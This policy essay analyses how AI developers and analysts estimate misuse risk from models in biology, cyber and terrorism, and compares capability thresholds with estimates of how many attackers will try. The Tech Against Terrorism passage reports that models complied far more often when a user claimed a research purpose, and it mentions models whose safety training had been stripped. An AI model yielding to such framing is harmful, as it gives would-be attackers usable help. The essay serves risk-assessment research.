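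Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20% and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of the work, so it followed the rule only if the new controls count as those safeguards. An advance commitment is less reliable if the company can revise it, or decide what it means, just as a model triggers it.

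Anthropic's decision in November concerned biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biological threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which covers novel weapons.

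To cross that threshold, a model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists on a team with millions of dollars. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists. The weapon must also be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The definition specifies the attacker's resources and the severity of the harm, but not how many such teams exist or how many want to attack.

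The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the finding, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is compatible with the finding, which covers only one model. A late warning would matter a lot because Anthropic recommends that, at the higher threshold, the industry protect models even against well-resourced attackers, and security of that standard would take time to build. A numerical risk estimate wouldn't have solved the problem, since it would have relied on much the same tests.

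### The risk judgement inside a threshold

Critics of capability thresholds object that every threshold implies a judgement about risk, even when that judgement is unstated. Suppose a safeguard costs society $20 million a year and would prevent 80% of a model's misuse. A developer that omits it because the model is below a threshold is acting as if the misuse would cost society less than $25 million a year. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, that is equivalent to about three deaths a year. The developer may be right, but others can't challenge the figure unless the developer states it.

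Defenders can reply that publishing a risk estimate may be worse than publishing none. A company could pick a number from a range as wide as Righetti's to land on whichever side of almost any risk tolerance suited it, and the number would look scientific. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate different stages of an attack so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

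However, describing risk in words can hide just as much as giving a number. Two people may agree that a model doesn't "significantly" raise the risk when one means that it raises the risk by less than 1% and the other means that it less than doubles it. A published range with reasons at least lets them see that they disagree. The objections to numerical estimates therefore apply mainly to single figures, and to figures that a company produces without outside review.

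A more practical objection is that waiting for a good estimate may delay cheap safeguards. How serious the delay is depends on whether the estimate could change the decision.

### When the estimate can wait

Suppose experts agree only that a model adds between $10 million and $10 billion of harm a year. The developer is considering two safeguards, a simple filter and a system for vetting every user. The figures are invented, and the safeguards' costs include the inconvenience to legitimate users.

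| | Filter | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost a year | $2 million | $400 million |
| Share of added harm prevented | 50% | 80% |
| Benefit if added harm is $10 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Benefit if added harm is $10 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Added harm at which it pays for itself | $4 million | $500 million |

The filter is worth its cost anywhere in the range, so the developer can install it without a better estimate. Waiting a year for one would forgo a net benefit of between $3 million and almost $5 billion.

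Vetting pays for itself only if the added harm exceeds $500 million. That figure is well inside the range, so here the decision depends on the estimate, and on whether the developer uses the median or the average. If every tenfold step in the range is equally likely, the median is about $320 million, too low to justify vetting, while the average is about $1.4 billion, which is high enough. If the developer installs the filter first and vetting would then prevent 80% of the remaining harm, the original harm has to exceed $1 billion for vetting to be worthwhile.

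The example assumes that the model can help attackers. If the developer isn't sure, it has to multiply the filter's benefits by the probability that the model can. The filter is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range only if that probability is at least 40%. In the earlier worked example, a positive uplift trial raises the developer's probability well above 40%, but a pass on the easy benchmark doesn't.

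## When have the two approaches judged the same threat differently?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a model without knowing whether the model could help novices make biological weapons. Sceptics doubted the danger was large, and a later trial gave them some support. Analysts have disagreed as much about terrorists' use of chatbots, two models with hacking skills, and nuclear terrorism after 2001.

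### Biological risk from mid-2025 models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security for the model's weights and a filter meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives much the same reason, saying the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

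The Opus 4 system card gives a level of concern for most of the biology tests that Anthropic ran. The table shows seven of them.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan for acquiring a weapon | 5 times the control group's marks (up to 2.8 times is acceptable) | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% is reassuring) | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% is reassuring) | 72% |
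| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| DNA-order test | Complete success for at least one pathogen | None |
| Questions about laboratory biology | Human level on all four sets | Three of four |

Opus 4 reached the level of concern on only two tests, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already done so on one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test. In the planning trial, the ratio was below 2.8, the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant made critical errors. But the groups were small. If each had nine people, and the margins Anthropic reports are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the true ratio was above or below the limit, and Anthropic judged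 the result too close to it to be reassuring.

Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 wasn't based only on the model's scores. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model even if it hadn't yet found that the protections were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it wanted to start finding their faults early. It also said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. The stronger safeguards are therefore weaker evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous than they might seem.

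The sceptics started by considering the attackers. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He thinks few people want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since warned that a large number of people might want to kill millions if they had an easy way to. The two men disagree mainly about N, the number of attempts, which none of the seven tests measures.

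Developers and sceptics also disagree about how much a good written plan helps in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many people think.

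A trial can detect little uplift when nearly everyone succeeds. Hong and colleagues' much larger trial is stronger evidence against a large effect, but it appeared only in February 2026.

By then the companies had newer models and were more worried about them. Transformer reports that Anthropic kept the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities", no longer just as a precaution. In December, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The trial tested older models, so it doesn't contradict these judgements, but no laboratory trial has confirmed them.

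Manheim and the developers disagree less about what to do. He says that most useful measures against biological attacks, such as screening DNA orders, have nothing to do with AI. Yet he also suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of models' training data, which could restrict legitimate research more than a narrow filter does. Anthropic expected its filter to affect only a small range of requests and to add moderate computing costs. Those burdens were light enough that even someone who thought an attack very unlikely could reasonably support the filter, without accepting that the risk had risen much.

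### Terrorists and chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026) reports that about a third of the answers from 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help. The researchers sent the models almost 2,500 requests, covering 26 of the roughly 150 ways they had identified to misuse AI for terrorism. All the requests were in English. The researchers asked no follow-up questions and didn't try to get round refusals, so a persistent user would probably get more.

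The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the requests was the same. Overall, the models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they refused at first and then answered.

Unlike most capability evaluations, this study mostly measured what models would do for a stranger with safeguards in place. A model that could provide a lot of information about explosives but reliably refuses to discuss them would do well in it.

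To check whether the answers went beyond public sources, the researchers had software agents run equivalent web searches. They assembled what a competent person could have found in a similar time and graded how much the models' answers added to it. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

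That comparison is much more informative than a refusal rate, but it compares texts that nobody had to use. One bad answer, out of about 90 in total, was also enough to put a model among the 15.

The one-third figure is a share of answers, not of models. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives it as 32% of requests, although its introduction refers to a third of chatbots. The average includes two models whose safety training outsiders had removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and all of those two models' compliant answers were useful, the other 25 models gave useful help about 27% of the time.

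The study's director, Adam Hadley, described it in a counterterrorism journal in July. Two months earlier, three scholars had argued in the same journal that people often overstate the threat. They accepted that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but found little evidence that it makes terrorists much better at carrying out attacks. They cited the historical record and the lack of known attacks using methods that AI had invented. They also worried that spending on hypothetical catastrophes would take money from other counterterrorism work.

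Hadley agrees with most of this, including the argument that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and adaptable tools. But he thinks a stripped model running on a private computer is that kind of tool, and no company can monitor or withdraw it. He and the scholars disagree about whether convenient access to advice leads to more attacks, or deadlier ones. The study can't settle this because it included no attackers, and most of the historical record predates capable chatbots.

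Other specialists gave DW more limited predictions. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't expect AI to cause many more attacks or make them more successful. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online extremism, sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. But she says a chatbot can validate people's grievances and reinforce what they already believe. If so, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks even without giving them technical help, and a test of weapons knowledge would not measure that effect.

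On 10 July, Antonia Juelich published interviews with former members of Boko Haram, which gave better evidence of what terrorists do with chatbots. The uses they described included weapons, attack planning, operational security and logistics, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Tech Against Terrorism had found that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and some kinds of planning. On this evidence, developers had applied their strongest protections to only some of the help that an armed group wants.

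Juelich's findings partly support both Hadley and the scholars, since the group used chatbots in its operations but only with familiar weapons. Neither side yet has good evidence of how much harm AI adds. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorism or other mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths, but some of those attacks might have happened without AI. DW mentions a 16-year-old in Finland who used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates, an attack he could presumably have carried out without it.

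### Two cyber models in April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached "High", the lower of its two cyber thresholds. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's 32-step cyber range but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic didn't have one. The difference in classification is therefore not evidence that Anthropic found its model less dangerous.

Anterola and colleagues reproduce the companies' rules. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, which it could do by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. The table applies each company's rule to both models.

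| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule | High | Probably at least High |
| Google's rule | Depends on how much harm it would add | Depends on how much harm it would add |
| Anthropic's rule | No threshold | No threshold |

The classification depends on the rule and hardly at all on the model. The two companies could have agreed about everything their tests found and still published different classifications. They could also have agreed about how many attackers there are, since OpenAI's rule doesn't take that number into account.

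Although Mythos Preview had crossed no threshold, Anthropic didn't release it to the public. It let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly with safeguards, although that model had crossed a threshold. Mythos Preview was therefore harder for an ordinary criminal to use than GPT-5.5.

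The lack of a threshold still matters, because Anthropic could have relaxed the restrictions without breaking any commitment about cyber risk. But OpenAI's handling of Astra four months later suggests that a written threshold may also leave a company a lot of discretion.

### Nuclear terrorism after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, US officials took the threat of unconventional terrorism seriously. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Many specialists were worried too. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 experts on national security and weapons proliferation. On average, they estimated that within ten years, somewhere in the world, there was about a 29% chance of a nuclear attack, a 33% chance of a biological attack, and a 40% chance of a radiological attack, which would spread radioactive material without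 a nuclear explosion.

Matthew Bunn reached almost the same figure for nuclear terrorism in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His model combines the number of groups that want a nuclear bomb, how often they try to get nuclear material, and their chances of obtaining it, making a working bomb and delivering it. With illustrative values, it gives a 29% chance of an attack in ten years, or about 3.4% a year. The values were largely judgements, so the match does not independently confirm the survey's figure.

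The political scientist John Mueller also multiplied probabilities, in *Atomic Obsession* (2009), but he concluded that the danger was tiny. He listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome. A group with a 50% chance of overcoming each one would succeed about once in a million attempts. Mueller thought one in three was more realistic, which lowers the chance of success to about one in 3.5 billion. The table includes his two values and some higher ones.

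| Chance of overcoming each barrier | Chance of overcoming all 20 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 85% | 1 in 26 |
| 95% | 1 in 3 |

If the chance of getting past each barrier were 85%, one attempt a year would imply a slightly higher risk than Bunn estimated. Someone who finds 50% plausible for a single barrier might not find 85% absurd, yet the resulting chances of overall success differ by a factor of about 40,000.

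The two men disagreed mainly about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each attempt had Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, even 100 attempts would have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an attack, so a disagreement about how often terrorists try couldn't explain the gap between their estimates.

Some of the gap comes from how Mueller and Bunn divided up the task. If a group has a 25% chance of making a bomb, an analyst who splits the work into four steps has to give each one about a 71% chance to get the same answer. Giving each step 50% cuts the estimate to 6%, although the work is no harder. Mueller's barriers are also unlikely to be independent, so his method tends to underestimate the risk. Bunn's few broad stages could lead to an overestimate, because an analyst can easily overlook obstacles within them.

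No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb since, which fits Mueller's view better but doesn't refute Bunn's. Even if the annual chance had been 3.4%, there would have been a 50% chance of no attack in the 20 years from 2006. The record therefore favours Mueller's view by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

The survey's forecasts look somewhat worse. No nuclear attack, major biological attack or major radiological attack occurred in the ten years. If the experts' average estimates had been right and the three risks independent, the chance of avoiding all three would have been about 29%. The experts also put the chance of a chemical attack at about 30%, which is harder to score. Terrorists in Iraq and Syria used chlorine and mustard gas with little effect, but the Syrian government carried out the deadliest chemical attack of the period in 2013, killing hundreds of people with the nerve agent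 sarin.

The forecasts may also have helped to prevent an attack. Bunn built his model partly to compare policies for keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and governments later removed or secured a good deal of that material. If those efforts lowered the risk, the lack of an attack is even weaker evidence that he overestimated the danger in 2006.

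## How could evidence on capability and evidence on actors be combined?

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism already combined the number of groups that want a bomb with their chances of making one, but he had to rely on judgement for both. People have proposed several ways to get better evidence on each, or to connect them. Parts of these have been tried, but rarely on AI and never all together.

### Tests designed around a type of attacker

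Zhang wants developers to decide which attacker a test represents before they run it. His June 2026 taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows his two worked examples.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts; advances the field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
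| Knowledge of the subject | None; complete mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a few; 100 or more people | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The test's design should depend on the actor's profile. For the lone researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with PhDs and testing whether the model helps them plan, because they already know the subject. For the criminals, he suggests testing over several sessions whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge of a target. The test's budget should also match the actor's. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme cost about $69 million in today's money.

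Developers could do this without new data on attackers. Zhang proposes that they publish the profiles in their safety policies and explain in each system card how their tests match those profiles. An independent body would audit this and record the profiles in a public registry before the results were known. Zhang reports no evaluation run this way, and even his own examples are hard to classify. The researcher in one example has used little beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the bottom tier for skill with AI, but Zhang chooses the second tier, which is for people who run their own models.

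A more serious doubt is that all six attributes describe an actor's capacity rather than motive. Time comes closest to motive, since someone who works on an attack for months presumably wants it to succeed. But an ordinary graduate student with a university laboratory, little money and a six-month project could have the same profile as the radicalised researcher.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) analyses AI in terms of affordances, which depend on what users want as well as what they can do. By that standard, Zhang's taxonomy partly answers the actor-centric objection. It specifies whose chance of success a test measures, but not how many such people will try.

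Suppose AI raises a lone researcher's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and a novice's from 1% to 4%. The novice gains more, but if researchers make one attempt every 10 years and novices make one every 50, the researchers account for more than three times as many extra successes. Zhang says users can add attributes, but a tier for motive wouldn't specify how often each group makes an attempt.

### Measuring what people achieve

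Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making "harmful capability uplift" a standard measure of safety. They define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. If the AI does just as well alone, an attacker needs little skill, and many more people could use it to mount an attack.

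Researchers have tried the basic comparison, but not often or well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, and the ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5 among those that report one. Four give no sample size, and the data are public for only one.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase. The next table shows estimates of how many participants those trials would need.

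| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | About 470 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 5 | About 50 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | About 530 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | About 130 |

The second and third rows start from the internet group's result in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. A trial of that size could reliably detect a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

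A fivefold threshold would also exclude skilled attackers, because anyone who already succeeds more than 20% of the time can't improve fivefold. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs succeed in the laboratory 20% of the time and account for most of the baseline risk. Doubling their success rate would raise the risk substantially but fall far short of the threshold.

The ratio is also unstable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. But if the AI gave no help and the true success rate was 1% in both groups, a trial with 75 people per group would still produce an infinite ratio about a quarter of the time.

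Since researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, they need safer tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. Researchers can check this between safe tasks, but they still have to extrapolate to the dangerous task. The formula Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration produces estimates that are far too high, giving a task with no similarity to the dangerous one a 68% chance of being a valid substitute.

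### How far is each attacker from causing harm?

Under the CSIS picture of ladders and gates, evaluators would first specify the harm, the attacker and the resources the attacker already has. They would then record which bottleneck the AI model eases, how much faster or more reliable the attack becomes, which obstacles remain, and whether the model also helps defenders.

CSIS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop such tests with other agencies and outside experts. The tests would compare novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without a model. With 75 people in each of the eight groups, they would need 600 participants. Nobody can recruit a state weapons programme, so a team of experts would have to stand in for one.

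Nobody has yet quantified how far an actor is from being able to carry out an attack, and counting the skills and materials they lack could mislead. A novice who lacks five skills that a model can teach may be closer to an attack than an expert who lacks one material that nobody will sell. Months of work remaining would be a more useful measure, because fewer people persist with a longer task. But it doesn't work for an attacker who can't get a necessary material at any price.

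Evidence on capability also leaves out motive. Some professional virologists may already have the skills to make a biological weapon, but very few of them want to.

### Letting intent depend on the chance of success

Righetti adjusts intent by hand in his existing model, but suggests that future work could link it to laboratory success in a formal one.

A simple version could look like this:

Attempts now = attempts before × (perceived chance now / perceived chance before)^s

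Here s measures how strongly attempts respond to the perceived chance of success. If s is 0, they don't respond, and if it is 1, doubling the perceived chance doubles the attempts. In Righetti's model, intent among STEM graduates doubles when their laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11%, which implies an s of about 0.29.

Suppose there is one attempt every ten years and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Before AI, the expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. The table shows what happens afterwards if attackers judge their chances correctly.

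| s | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0030 | 3-fold |
| 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.0041 | 4.1-fold |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0090 | 9-fold |

But attackers may misjudge their chances of success. If they wrongly believe that AI has raised the chance to 10%, and s is 1, attempts rise tenfold, and so do successes, even if the model gives no help. An uplift trial would not detect this danger, because it comes from the model's reputation. The formula must also stop holding at some point, because a limited number of people want to carry out such an attack.

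Analysts of bioterrorism risk have argued about a similar idea. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents, using experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make particular choices. In 2008 a National Research Council committee objected that those choices should be an output of the analysis rather than an input, because terrorists observe a country's defences and adapt. The committee proposed three alternatives, including a game-theoretic model and one in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack.

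DHS (2008) replied that the proposed models assumed terrorists would know which choices did the most damage, something even the US government couldn't always predict. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists thought would happen, which DHS said did not exist. It added that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when giving probabilities.

Estimating s from past attempts would be just as hard. If researchers found three serious attempts in one 30-year period and six in the next, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about a quarter of the time. They would also need to know how difficult the attackers thought the task was in each period.

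### Mixed panels

A panel could at least make its assumptions about s explicit. Terrorism scholars would estimate how many attempts to expect if the chance of success were 1%, and how many if it were 10%. If they expected one attempt a decade at 1% and two at 10%, that would imply an s of 0.3. Evaluators and weapons specialists would estimate the actual chance of success, so each group would answer only questions in its own field.

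Righetti's review came close to a mixed panel. His six experts included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons and terrorism, Kathleen Vogel, who studies tacit knowledge, and Jon Laurent, who builds AI systems for science. Participants saw a summary of one another's estimates and reasons, and could then revise their own. But everyone estimated every parameter, including those outside their field.

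A panel should calculate the risk from each person's answers before combining them, because medians taken separately needn't move together. In the AI scenario, the experts' median probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but their median for expected deaths, which the organisers took separately, rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Even with this method, nobody could check the panel's estimates of very rare attacks within a reasonable time, and agreement might only mean that the members had persuaded one another.

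### Sharing evidence on attempts

Governments and AI companies each have evidence that the other lacks. Righetti expects government agencies with private information to have more ways to narrow the range of estimates for intent. AI companies can see requests from people whom no agency is watching.

Researchers could compare lists of suspects from the police and a company to estimate how many people neither has found. Suppose the police know of 20 people planning a certain kind of attack, the company has flagged 15, and 5 are on both lists. The company has found a quarter of the people the police know about, so if the lists are independent, its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total. That total would be 60, including 30 on neither list. But careful attackers may avoid both lists, in which case the true number would be higher. For biological attacks, the lists might be too short to overlap.

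False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its filter detects 9 of them while wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of the others. The company would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be attackers. A small change to the filter could look like a surge in malicious intent. Sending those names to the police would also be a serious intrusion. A company might therefore share only totals, but then nobody could match the lists.

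Some governments already combine the two kinds of evidence. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials combine assessments of attackers' intent, attackers' capability and targets' vulnerability into a single likelihood. But when that likelihood changes, outsiders can't tell from the figure alone whether the cause was new evidence about attackers or a new AI model.

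Analysts with access to secret information may still give it too little weight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US non-profit, criticised the DHS process for relying on capabilities and giving little weight to what was known about adversaries' intent.

### Ranges beside a written account of motive

Some specialists in terrorism risk recommend a "semi-quantitative" assessment, in which analysts report numbers alongside evidence they can't quantify. Analysts might estimate that a new AI model makes a lone attacker two to five times as likely to succeed, and that lone attackers make between 0.1 and 3 attempts a year. They would also explain in writing who these people are, why they might want to cause an epidemic, and what holds others back.

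Righetti's report already resembles this. Alongside his figures for intent, he gives arguments that very few people want an epidemic and arguments that more might, such as the appeal of a shocking new weapon.

The ranges need to show how large each risk is, as well as how the threats rank. The National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security for publishing only relative scores, because officials couldn't tell from them whether the top-ranked threat was likely or extremely unlikely. Its committee didn't expect precise probabilities, but thought decision-makers needed a rough idea of how large they were.

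The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst lowers the range for attempts because most terrorist groups have supporters to protect. An official who reads that argument in the written account may lower the range again. To prevent this, the account should specify which evidence the range already reflects and what new evidence would change it. Officials may also skip the account and use the middle of the range, or read only the arguments that support what they already believe.
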